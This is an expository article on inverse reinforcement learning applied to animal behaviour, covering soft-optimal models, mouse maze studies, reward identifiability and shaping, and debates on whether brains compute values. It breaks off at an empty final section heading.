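# Inverse reinforcement learning on animal behaviour and its comparison with neural data

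## How a reward is inferred from what an animal does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of statistical methods that infer from recorded behaviour a reward function that would explain it. It is the reverse of reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as possible. Engineers developed IRL largely to teach robots by example and to predict drivers' routes. Since the 2010s neuroscientists have applied it to worms, rats, birds and mice.

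Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, analysed the paths of mice that roamed a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. At each node a mouse had up to four options: stay, go left, go right or turn back. Ten of the mice were short of water and could drink from a port at the end of one branch. Ten others had free access to water outside the experiment and had no port in the maze. The record contains the mice's positions and turns but not their thirst, curiosity or attraction to the home cage, so an experimenter who wants to know about these motives has to infer them from the paths. The paths suggest that even the thirsty mice explored for the sake of exploring, as well as to get water.

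### States, rewards and values

Modellers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. The state s is the animal's situation, here the node where the mouse stands, and the action a is what it does next. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In a maze with fixed walls, a left turn from a given node always leads to the same place, so these probabilities are all zero or one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the animal's earlier route. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

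The reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, for how good it is at that moment. "Reward" here means this number, not the water a mouse drinks. The model reflects the water only if the node for the water port receives a high number, and an empty corridor may receive one too if mice keep going there. A discount factor γ, between zero and one, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

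These ingredients determine the value function V(s), the total future reward expected from a state, with later reward discounted. A state's value can easily differ from its reward. For example, the corridor just before the water port may carry no reward but still have a high value because it leads to water. Modellers also use an action value, Q(s,a), which is the same total for an animal that starts in state s by taking action a.

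An agent that always chose the best action would have action values that satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation: the value of an action now equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. No real mouse behaves like that. A single wrong turn would have probability zero under such a model, and one night's data would refute it. Studies of animals therefore tend to use a softened form:

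Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ log Σ exp Q(s′,a′) ]

Here E averages over the possible next states s′, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. The expression log Σ exp stands where the maximum stood, and comes out a little above it: for two actions worth 2 and 1 it gives 2.31, where the maximum is 2. The matching rule for choice is the soft-optimal policy,

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′)

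which picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. The same two actions then have probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. If both values double, to 4 and 2, the split becomes 88 to 12. The overall size of the rewards thus fixes how consistent the animal is, and for this reason Ashwood and colleagues need no separate parameter for randomness.

Two different assumptions can explain why a model gives some probability to actions other than the best one. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are, so poor turns count as random mistakes. Economists reached the same formulas from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version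 in which the agent always picks the best action, but some of its reasons are hidden from the observer and change from moment to moment. If those hidden reasons follow a particular probability distribution, the two agents have identical choice probabilities. A good fit therefore does not show whether a mouse was careless or had reasons missing from the record.

### Fitting the reward

IRL uses the equations above, which derive behaviour from a reward, to infer the reward from behaviour. It does this by maximum likelihood, searching for the reward function that makes the observed actions as probable as possible. In the procedure Gleave and Toyer describe, the computer starts with a guess at the reward, often a random one, and solves the soft Bellman equation for it to get a policy. It scores the policy by summing the logarithms of the probabilities the policy gave to the animal's actual actions.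 It then adjusts the reward in the direction that raises the score, and repeats these steps until the score stops rising.

Suppose that at the last junction of a maze, a left turn leads to water and a right turn to a dead end, and that the run ends either way. A mouse turns left on eight runs out of ten. Let the right turn have reward zero and the left turn an unknown reward θ. With a first guess of θ = 0, the model predicts left turns on half the runs. The mouse went left more often than that, so the algorithm raises θ until the predicted share reaches 80 per cent, at θ ≈ 1.39. In a full maze, the algorithm likewise adjusts the reward for each feature of the environment in proportion to the gap between how often the animal met that feature and how often the model's agent would have met it.

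We can add a junction one step earlier, where one turn leads to the original junction and the other ends the run with no reward. With γ at 0.9, the soft equation gives the onward turn a value of 0.9 × 1.61, or 1.45, and predicts that the mouse takes it 81 per cent of the time. That is slightly more often than it turns towards the water at the original junction, even though the water is now further away, because the model includes an entropy bonus. The expected reward at the original junction is only 1.11, and the other 0.50 of its soft value of 1.61 is credit for having a choice. Whether a mouse values having a choice is an open question. The bonus comes from the form of the model and enters every value the model assigns.

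Before the fit can start, the experimenter also has to specify what counts as a state, which actions exist and how the maze is laid out. Ashwood and colleagues let the reward depend only on the node and tried a range of discount factors. Like most such fits, theirs assumes that the animal already knows the maze. Their procedure for selecting similar runs also happened to drop roughly the first 25 from each mouse, which suits this assumption. Even with all these choices fixed, many reward functions can produce the same policy.

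### Where the method came from

The idea of inferring rewards from behaviour is older than the name "inverse reinforcement learning". Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem for control systems in 1964, and in 1987 John Rust used a related method to estimate the preferences behind sequences of economic decisions. Machine learning adopted the formulation in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). The uses they list include finding "the reward function being optimized by a natural system", and Rawat and Rust quote them on reinforcement learning as a potential model of how humans and animals learn. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Because many rewards fitted it, they preferred one that separated the observed policy as far as possible from its alternatives.

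Looking for a reward under which the observed behaviour clearly beats every alternative works badly when the behaviour is imperfect, because there may be no such reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best path with a probability distribution over paths. Many distributions reproduce the average features of the observed paths, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, which builds in no preference beyond what the data require. Paths with equal reward are then equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

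The test case was taxi driving in Pittsburgh, with more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. The predicted route matched the one driven for 78.8 per cent of the distance on average, and for at least 90 per cent of the distance on 53.0 per cent of trips. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4 and 43.1 per cent, so the learned reward improved the predictions modestly.

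The 2008 formula suits settings where each action has a certain outcome. Gleave and Toyer explain that when outcomes depend on chance, the formula describes an agent that behaves as though it could count on being lucky. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by measuring how unpredictable each action is given only what the agent could have known at the time. Ashwood and colleagues extended this "causal" version, which leads to the soft Bellman equation given above, for their mice. The two versions agree in a maze with fixed walls.

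### Scoring a fit

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts an animal's actions by the log-likelihood per decision. This is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each action the animal took, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A model that gives four options equal probability scores −2 bits per decision, and one that predicts every action correctly with certainty scores 0. A score of −1 means the model typically gave the animal's action a probability of one half. The toy fit above raised the score from −1 to −0.72.

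A model's score on the data used to fit it is inflated, because a reward function with a separate adjustable value for each of 127 nodes can fit chance details of the night's runs. Researchers therefore set some runs aside for testing. Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 160 runs from the thirsty mice and scored it on another 40. They also used those 40 runs to decide how complex the reward function should be, so the score is likely to be somewhat optimistic, though less so than a score on the fitted runs.

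Held-out prediction, meaning prediction of behaviour recorded under the same conditions but left out of the fit, is a limited test of a reward. A table of how often mice turned left, right or back at each node contains no reward or value. Given enough data, it would still predict the held-out runs as well as any fixed reward function defined on the same nodes, because such a function can at best reproduce the table. A high score is therefore good evidence about the policy, but much weaker evidence that anything in the animal corresponds to the reward.

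### Prediction errors and dopamine

If a brain does use values, it has to learn them, and the leading proposal is that it learns them from a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a very simple version for experiments in which an animal chooses repeatedly among a few options. After each choice, the option's value moves by a fixed fraction of the error. With a fraction of 0.2 and a reward of 1 each time, the value climbs from 0 to 0.20 and then to 0.36, while the error shrinks from 1 to 0.80 and then to 0.64. If the next choice of that option brings no reward, the error is −0.36 and the value falls. In a maze, most steps bring no reward, so the error also has to include changes in expected future reward.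 It becomes r + γV(s′) − V(s), and turning into the branch that leads to the water can produce a positive error well before the mouse gets there. In these models the experimenter knows the reward and estimates how the animal learned from it, whereas IRL has to estimate the reward itself.

Dopamine is the usual candidate for carrying this prediction error in the brain. Small groups of cells in the midbrain release it, mainly into the striatum, a region involved in learning and selecting actions. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from such cells in monkeys and found that they fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably preceded the juice, the cells fired at the cue and responded little to the juice itself. When the expected juice did not arrive, their firing dropped below its resting rate at about the time the juice was due. A prediction error should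 rise, vanish and turn negative in the same way. Dopamine also varies with movement and novelty, however, and some researchers argue that it adjusts action tendencies directly, without any stored values. But experimenters can now track its release with fluorescent sensors while a mouse moves freely, which makes it a natural signal to compare with an inferred reward.

### Neural match and transfer

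Comparing inferred rewards with neural data is one of two ways to go beyond held-out prediction. Ashwood and colleagues suggest correlating the rewards they infer with recorded neural activity. If an inferred reward rises and falls with a neural signal that was not used in the fit, and tracks that signal more closely than running speed or position in the maze does, that is a reason to think the brain computes something like it.

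The comparison with neural data depends heavily on how value is defined, as the last junction of the toy maze shows. If value is ordinary expected reward, a left turn there gives a prediction error of +0.28 and a right turn −1.11. With the soft value, both errors are negative, at −0.22 and −1.61. These are the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities of the two turns. The soft-value error equals the logarithm of the action's probability whenever each action has only one possible outcome, so the turn frequencies alone would have given the same numbers. A neural signal that followed these errors might therefore reflect only how unusual the action was.

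The other test is transfer, which means predicting behaviour under conditions that differ from those of the fit. For example, the experimenter blocks a corridor or moves the port, solves the soft Bellman equation again with the old reward function and the new layout, and compares the result with what the mice do. The table of turn frequencies is of little use here because it records only turns made in the old layout. Transfer can also separate reward functions that held-out prediction cannot. Rawat and Rust explain that rewards that account equally well for behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour once the transitions change. Devaluation, in which a mouse drinks its fill before the run, changes the reward but not the maze. An animal that acts on the current value of water should lose interest in the port straight away, while one that has only acquired a tendency to turn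 left may keep turning left for a while. A failed prediction is harder to interpret after a change of layout, because a mouse that has not yet discovered the blocked corridor will take the wrong turn whatever it wants.

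## Why behaviour alone does not settle the reward

An experimenter who watched a mouse in one maze for long enough could learn its policy exactly, including the probability of its rarest turn. Even with no sampling error, they could not identify the mouse's reward function from that policy alone, because different reward functions can produce the same policy. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly which reward functions the experimenter would be unable to tell apart.

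If the mouse always took the best action, its behaviour would reveal very little about its reward. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. A soft-optimal policy is more informative, because how often the mouse takes the worse turn depends on how much worse that turn is. But many different rewards would still fit the same behaviour.

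### Constants, shaping and scale

The simplest change that leaves no trace in behaviour is an added constant. In a task that never ends, with γ at 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The policy depends only on differences between action values, so it stays the same. The zero point of an inferred reward therefore means nothing: a node with a reward of 2 may be pleasant, or just less unpleasant than the rest of the maze. (If runs can end, the constant does matter, because longer runs collect it more often.)

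Potential-based shaping is a much larger freedom. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with zero for states where the run ends. Then let the reward depend on the next state as well, and change it to

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state, never alters which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this change lowers every soft action value in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the soft-optimal policy does not change either. This happens because the added terms cancel along a route. The mouse gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, which discounting reduces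 to γΦ(s′). Over a whole route, only −Φ of the starting state is left, and that is the same for every route from there.

In the toy maze with two junctions, the left turn at the last junction originally had a reward of 1.39 and nothing else had any. Shaping the reward by giving that junction a potential of 1 changes the reward to 0.90 for the turn towards it, 0.39 for the left turn and −1 for the right turn. The mouse still heads for the last junction 81 per cent of the time and turns left there 80 per cent of the time. The original rewards describe a mouse that wants only water, while the shaped rewards describe one that also likes arriving at the junction and dislikes leaving it. Because both produce the same behaviour, observing the mouse in this maze cannot show which description is correct.

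The third freedom is that larger rewards and more random choices can offset each other. The general soft-optimal policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ, the temperature, sets how random the choices are. Doubling both the rewards and λ leaves the policy unchanged. Ashwood and colleagues in effect set λ to 1, which is harmless for one animal but matters when comparing animals. With λ at 1, a mouse that turns towards water on 80 per cent of runs has a water reward of 1.39, and one that does so on 95 per cent has a reward of 2.94. The second mouse may be thirstier, or it may want water just as much as the first and make fewer mistakes, with λ at 0.47.

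### A reward that fits any policy

These freedoms have a drastic consequence when the reward can take a separate value for every state and action. Take any policy π that gives each available action some probability, however small, and define the reward as

r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

Write V(s) for the soft value of a state, log Σ exp Q(s,a). With the new reward, the soft Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = log Σ π(a|s) exp( γ E[V(s′)] )

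Suppose V is zero everywhere. The exponential is then 1, the probabilities sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the equation holds. No other solution exists. Let M be the largest value of any state. The right-hand side is the logarithm of a weighted average of terms no greater than exp(γM), so no state can be worth more than γM. Hence M ≤ γM, and with γ below one that is possible only if M is zero or negative. The same argument applied to the smallest value shows that it is zero or positive. Every value is therefore zero, Q(s,a) equals log π(a|s), and the soft-optimal policy is

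exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′) = π(a|s) / 1 = π(a|s)

which is the policy we started from. The layout of the maze and the discount factor entered only as multipliers of V, and V is zero, so the result holds for any maze and any discount factor below one. Probabilities of exactly zero are excluded because their logarithm is minus infinity. With a temperature other than 1, the reward is λ log π.

In such a model no place is better than any other, because the average reward at each node is negative and exactly cancels the entropy bonus the agent earns there. The agent turns left more often than right at a node because left turns have the higher reward there, but they have that reward because the mouse turned left more often, so the rewards only restate the turn frequencies.

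Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits a mouse that plans its route to water, one that has acquired turning habits by direct policy learning, and one that chooses at random, with weighted odds, at each node. When every state and action has its own free reward, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be fitted well, so a good fit cannot show that the animal pursues a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a matching result for finite data in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a set of candidate policies, IRL and maximum-likelihood fitting of the policy are the same problem.

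The log-policy reward is one member of a family. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy without zeros, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal and v the value function:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

So once λ is fixed, every reward that fits is the log-policy reward plus a shaping term. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. If all four options were open at each of the labyrinth's 127 nodes, there would be 508 rewards to find. The four probabilities at a node sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 381 independent numbers. That leaves 127 numbers free, one shaping value per node.

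Because of this freedom, an experimenter who had measured average dopamine at every node could set v equal to the measurements and compute a reward that reproduces the mouse's behaviour perfectly. The values would also match dopamine perfectly, but the match would be uninformative because they were copied from the measurements. A match is informative only if some restriction on the reward fixed the values before anyone looked at the neural data.

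### Moving the water

At the last junction alone, a reward of ln 4 (1.39) for reaching water exactly fits the mouse's 80 per cent of left turns. Rewards of ln 0.8 (−0.22) for turning left and ln 0.2 (−1.61) for turning right fit equally well, but do not depend on water. For each turn, the second set of rewards is lower than the first by ln 5, so the two differ only by shaping in the original maze.

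Now suppose the experimenter moves the water to the right arm and the mouse learns this. The model predicts 80 per cent right turns if the reward is for water, and 80 per cent left turns, as before, if it is for turning left. A mixture can also fit the original behaviour. Rewards of ln 2 for water and ln 2 for turning left add up to ln 4 in the original maze, but they predict an even split after the move. For any percentage between 0 and 100, there is a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly and predicts that percentage of right turns after the move.

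Shaping alone does not cause this difference in predictions. Subtracting ln 5 from the reward for every outcome at the junction gives ln 0.8 for reaching water and ln 0.2 for reaching a dead end. As long as these rewards stay attached to the outcomes, the model still predicts 80 per cent right turns after the move. The predictions differ only when the experimenter attaches the rewards to the turns instead. In the original maze a left turn always led to water, so the record does not show how the mouse would value a left turn that led to a dead end.

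Skalse and colleagues show this in general for rewards that may depend on the next state. In a known environment and at a given temperature, the soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which is any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. This includes arbitrary changes to the reward of transitions that never happen. If the environment's transitions then change, a reward function can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still give any expected reward to each state-action pair whose outcomes have changed. Without further assumptions, the old behaviour therefore does not constrain the expected rewards of those pairs. If the reward depends only on state and action, shaping is the only remaining ambiguity, but the experimenter has then already assumed that the reward stays with the turn even when its outcome changes.

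### What a restricted reward can and cannot determine

IRL adds information beyond a table of turn frequencies when the experimenter rules out some rewards in advance. Ashwood and colleagues let the reward depend only on the node, which normally excludes the log-policy reward because that reward differs between turns from the same node. This restriction also makes the model refutable, because 127 node rewards cannot reproduce every possible combination of 381 turn probabilities.

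A state-only reward can sometimes be recovered from a single maze. If the reward at a node is the same whichever way the mouse turns, only what lies ahead can explain a preference between turns. With fixed walls, for turns a and b leading to nodes x and y,

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ [ V(x) − V(y) ]

Each pair of turn frequencies thus measures how much more valuable one neighbouring node is than another. Linking these comparisons across the maze gives the values and then the rewards, but sometimes the comparisons cannot all be linked. On a chessboard where the mouse must move one square at every step, every move from a black square leads to a white one, and every move from a white square leads to a black one. The mouse's choices therefore compare white squares only with white and black only with black, so the difference in value between the two colours stays unknown. It can be worked out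 if the mouse is also allowed to stay put, because some choices are then between a black square and a white one.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition for recovering a reward from behaviour in one environment. It assumes that a reward depending only on the state can explain the behaviour. The behaviour then determines that reward up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant function of the state, there is at least one state where the choice of action changes the function's expected next value.

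Even a state-only reward does not resolve the junction example. It rules out a preference for left turns but not a preference for the left arm, because the arm is a place. A model whose states are nodes assigns the left arm a high reward but does not represent water. The fit therefore cannot show whether that reward would move with the water port, and the researcher has to decide.

Another restriction is to build the reward as a weighted sum of a few maps, each a fixed pattern of reward over the maze, such as one centred on water and one on home. If the maps are known, only the weights are unknown. Rolland and colleagues give an example from economics, in which they simulate a firm with 400 states and observe it under two levels of market volatility. An unrestricted reward was not identifiable, because a matrix that needed rank 799 had rank 552. When they restricted the reward to three known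 features (sales, capital and investment), they recovered it exactly. They knew which features to use because they had built the simulation, but nobody has a list of the right features for a mouse.

Smoothness and sparsity rules are preferences among rewards. A smoothness rule favours rewards that change little from one moment to the next, while a sparsity rule favours rewards that are zero in most states. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, revive Ng and Russell's original method, which uses a sparsity rule, and recommend it to neuroscientists partly because its answers are reproducible. In their 16-by-16 gridworld, the recovered reward led to the right action in 94 per cent of states, and its cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. But when several rewards fit the data equally well, the rule alone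 determines which one is selected. Two laboratories that apply the same rule to the same data will therefore agree even if the animal's reward is neither smooth nor sparse.

### Rewards that change over time

A reward that can change over time is even harder to identify, because each time step adds its own ambiguity. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a fixed number of steps, known transitions and a policy that may differ at each step. The rewards that fit such a policy have the form Cao and colleagues found, except that each step has its own freely chosen value function. In a maze of 127 nodes, 50 steps would leave 6,350 numbers to choose freely.

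One way to narrow the set of possible rewards is to assume that the reward switches rarely. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as some constant reward can explain the policy throughout it. When none can, it records a switch and begins a new interval. They prove that, given the exact policy, the algorithm finds a reward with the fewest possible switches in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Several rewards may share that minimum, though, and the proof does not guarantee that the animal's own reward is among them.

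Estimating the policy accurately also takes a lot of data. In a simulated 5-by-5 gridworld with 50 steps and five true switches, Shehab and colleagues' algorithm needed 8 million trajectories to find all five switches every time. It found 3.5 on average with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. Ashwood and colleagues had 200 selected runs from their thirsty mice. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Shehab and colleagues estimate the policy separately at each step, so they cannot pool data across steps as a method that assumes smoothness can. Still, it suggests that rewards inferred from animal data will depend heavily on the method's assumptions.

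Shehab and colleagues' second approach uses as few maps as possible, none of them specified beforehand. It recovered a home map and a water map from simulated behaviour, and the resulting rewards also predicted choices well in altered gridworlds. But any set of maps can be recombined into infinitely many others that span the same rewards, so the researchers aligned the recovered maps with the true ones before comparing them. With a real mouse there are no true maps to align with, so a map that looks like "home" may come from only one of many equally good ways to divide up the same reward.

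### Observing the animal in more than one environment

Data from a changed environment can resolve ambiguity that would otherwise require assumptions. At the junction, let w be the reward for water and l the reward for turning left. The original behaviour fixes only their sum, w + l = 1.39. Suppose the water moves to the right and the mouse, knowing this, turns right on 60 per cent of runs. Then w − l = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the two equations give w = 0.90 and l = 0.49, so the mouse finds both the water and turning left rewarding.

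Rolland and colleagues prove the general version. In each of the two environments, the reward can be written in terms of that environment's policy and its unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives a system of linear equations in the two value functions. With n states, the system has 2n unknowns, and it can never determine an added constant. The reward is identifiable up to that constant if and only if the system's matrix has rank 2n − 1. The matrix has one block of rows for each action, stacked vertically, and each block consists of I − γ₁T₁ beside I − γ₂T₂, where I is the identity matrix and T₁ and T₂ hold the action's transition probabilities in the two environments.

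The theorem assumes that the reward and the temperature are the same in both environments, that the agent is soft-optimal in each, and that the experimenter knows the transitions and discount factors. In a simulated gridworld of 100 states, changing the probability of a random slip from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to identify the reward, as was using two agents with different discount factors in the same gridworld. With mice, experimenters can change the environment by moving walls, though they cannot set the discount factor. Rolland and colleagues note that a single agent is enough if its environment changes and it adapts.

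Some rewards cannot be identified from behaviour, however many environments the experimenter tries. Suppose the laboratory lights go on and off on a schedule that nothing in the maze affects. A mouse may greatly prefer darkness, but its choices never reveal this because no turn brings darkness sooner. Rolland and colleagues prove that a variable of this kind, whose future depends only on its own past, always prevents full identification of an unrestricted reward. Thirst is not such a variable, because drinking changes it.

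An agent's behaviour in a new environment can be predicted without fully identifying its reward, provided that all the rewards that fit its behaviour in the observed environments imply the same behaviour in the new one. Rolland and colleagues show that this condition holds exactly when observing the agent in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a simulated gridworld with wind, data from four agents under different winds were enough to predict the optimal policy under a new wind distribution, although the reward remained unidentifiable.

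These conditions are either met or not, and an experiment that meets them can still provide almost no information about the reward. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, make this point about competing firms. A firm observed against rivals whose probabilities of entering a market are 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 has formally faced three different environments, but estimates based on such small differences are too imprecise to be useful. In the junction example, suppose that instead of moving the water, the experimenter puts it on the left in 99 per cent of runs, and the mouse knows this. With the rewards just calculated, left turns fall from 80 per cent to 79.7 per cent, and detecting that drop would take more than 100,000 runs in each condition. To learn about an animal's reward, an experimenter has to change something that strongly affects its choices.

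### When the model of the animal is wrong

The theorems also assume that the model correctly describes how the animal chooses. Skalse and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their results, since real behaviour is unlikely to match any such model perfectly. A flexible reward function tends to compensate for the mismatch, so the model fits the behaviour well but the inferred reward is wrong.

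Wrong assumptions about what the animal knows can distort the inferred reward the most. Suppose the experimenter moves the water to the right arm, but the mouse does not notice and still turns left 80 per cent of the time. If the experimenter assumes that the mouse knows the layout and explains its turns by a reward for water, the model will fit perfectly with a reward of −1.39, and the experimenter will conclude that a thirsty mouse avoids water. Economists call this assumption about knowledge rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one. They add that if the reward is already known, one can infer the agent's beliefs instead. Behaviour in a single environment does not generally determine both the reward and the beliefs.

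Mistakes about how the animal plans produce smaller errors that are easier to overlook. In the maze with two junctions, the turn towards the last junction has no reward of its own, but a mouse with a discount factor of 0.9 takes it 81 per cent of the time. If the experimenter assumes 0.5, the discounted value of the water is too low to explain this, and a reward function that is free to vary makes up the difference by giving the turn an extra 0.64. If the mouse instead chooses softly between actions but values them by expected reward under the best later choices, with no entropy bonus, it takes the turn 78 per cent of the time. Fitting a model that includes the bonus then gives the turn a reward of −0.20, as if the mouse slightly disliked it.

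Some errors come from the assumption used to make the reward identifiable. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. An experimenter might likewise assume that staying still is worth zero at every node. This fixes one number per node, which is as many as the policy leaves undetermined, so only one reward fits the behaviour. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is false, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The assumption would be false for a mouse that likes to rest in some corners and not in others.

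A restricted reward can at least expose the error. If only water may carry a reward, no single value for it can reproduce both 78 per cent at the earlier junction and 80 per cent at the last one under the model with the entropy bonus, and enough runs would reveal the misfit. But a restriction can also hide a mistake. A mouse that turns towards water on 95 per cent of runs while thirsty, and on 65 per cent once it has drunk, averages 80 per cent if the two periods are equally long. A fixed water reward of 1.39 matches that average but does not describe the mouse's behaviour in either period.

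## Animals that may learn actions without computing values

IRL models an animal as choosing by comparing the values of its options. Some neuroscientists doubt that animals usually do this, and think they often learn which actions to take without computing the values of those actions. If they are right, an experimenter could model the maze, the discount factor and the mouse's beliefs correctly and still be wrong about how the mouse chooses.

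The dispute mixes three claims that should be kept separate: that a mouse behaves as if it maximised a reward, that some process in its brain represents that reward or the value that follows from it, and that this representation causes the mouse's choices. Behaviour alone can support the first claim. To show that the brain represents a value, researchers have to record from it. To show that the value drives choice, they have to alter the representation and see whether the choices change.

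The economist Milton Friedman made only the as-if claim. He compared people making economic decisions to a trained billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he had a sophisticated grasp of geometry but doesn't need one. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, complain that neuroscientists have generally gone further and assumed that the brain contains the quantities in economists' formulas.

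IRL can assign values to an animal that behaves as if it used them, even though no process in its brain represents or calculates them. A good fit cannot rule this out, because IRL with a flexible enough reward can reproduce almost any policy, however the animal acquired it.

### Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex

Hayden and Niv define value narrowly, as a single number for an item's worth that is measured on a scale common to food, water and rest and does not depend on what else is on offer. This definition is closer to IRL's reward function than to its value function, though a brain would need such a common scale to add up future rewards of different kinds. They accept that brains can compute values when necessary but deny that brains usually choose this way.

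Their argument starts from the premise that choosing does not require values. Someone offered an orange or a car can decide based on whether they are thirsty or need to travel, without assigning a value to either. People can also compare options one feature at a time, moving to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Honeybee swarms choose nest sites similarly. Sites differ on roughly 20 relevant features, but each scout assesses only three or four, and poorly. The scouts then compete to recruit followers to their sites. No bee calculates a site's overall quality, and the scouts' signals correlate weakly with it.

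Choices do not always fit a scale of values. A fixed rule of thumb can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible if each option has a single value and the person always prefers the higher one. IRL with one reward per option would fail on such choices, but a model with a separate reward for each option in each pair would fit them perfectly. Hayden and Niv see a similar risk of explaining any choice when value can depend on what the animal has just eaten, chosen or seen. If a history-dependent value can explain any choice, it adds nothing to an explanation based on the history alone. The same objection applies to IRL models whose rewards change over time, unless something limits those changes.

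The remaining premise concerns recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe above the eyes where many studies have found activity that correlates with value. In an early study of monkeys by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign of relative preference, which results from a comparison, whereas a value should be an input to it. They add that most neurons in the region show no relation to value, and that some fire less as value rises. When an experiment has only three or four options, a neuron that responds to the identity of one juice may seem to respond to its value.

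Recordings from monkeys that had no choice to make partly answer this. Imaizumi, Tymula and colleagues (2022), in *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry*, showed two monkeys one lottery at a time, each pairing one of ten amounts of liquid with one of ten probabilities of getting it. Of 686 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and striatum, 164 changed their firing in the same direction for larger amounts and higher probabilities. The researchers described this activity with a formula from economics that multiplies the subjective worth of the amount by the subjective weight of the probability. A simple network model that pooled the neurons' signals reconstructed the attitudes to risk that the monkeys had shown when choosing between lotteries on other trials. These results are hard to explain if the neurons only encode a few juices. But a monkey that sees one lottery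 may still compare it with the usual offer, and Hayden and Niv mention evidence that responses to a lone first offer also reflect how likely the animal is to take it.

They propose a stricter test of whether neurons represent value on a common scale. If neurons do, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice presented together for the first time should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. The activity should also stay the same when an experimenter changes an animal's preference without changing the worth of the juice, for instance by mere exposure. When they wrote, they knew of no study that had tested whether neural values add up this way.

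Ballesta and colleagues tested the causal claim by electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys. According to their paper, *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, suitable currents biased choices by raising the value of individual offers, and stronger currents disrupted both the computation and the comparison of values. This is good evidence that the region contributes to such choices, but weaker evidence about the value scale, since a current that altered a relative preference would also bias choices. Hayden and Niv regard this as a problem of principle, because nobody can tell a value neuron from a preference neuron if value always matches preference, and it is unclear how to measure value if it doesn't.

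The monkeys' task also suited valuation. Earlier work on rodents had given conflicting results, but in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues found that part of the orbitofrontal cortex was closely involved when mice chose between different juices in varying amounts. However, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, stress that animals do not need the region for simple decisions about options whose worth they have directly experienced. A mouse running to a familiar water port for the hundredth time seems closer to that case than to the choice between juices.

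### Learning a policy directly

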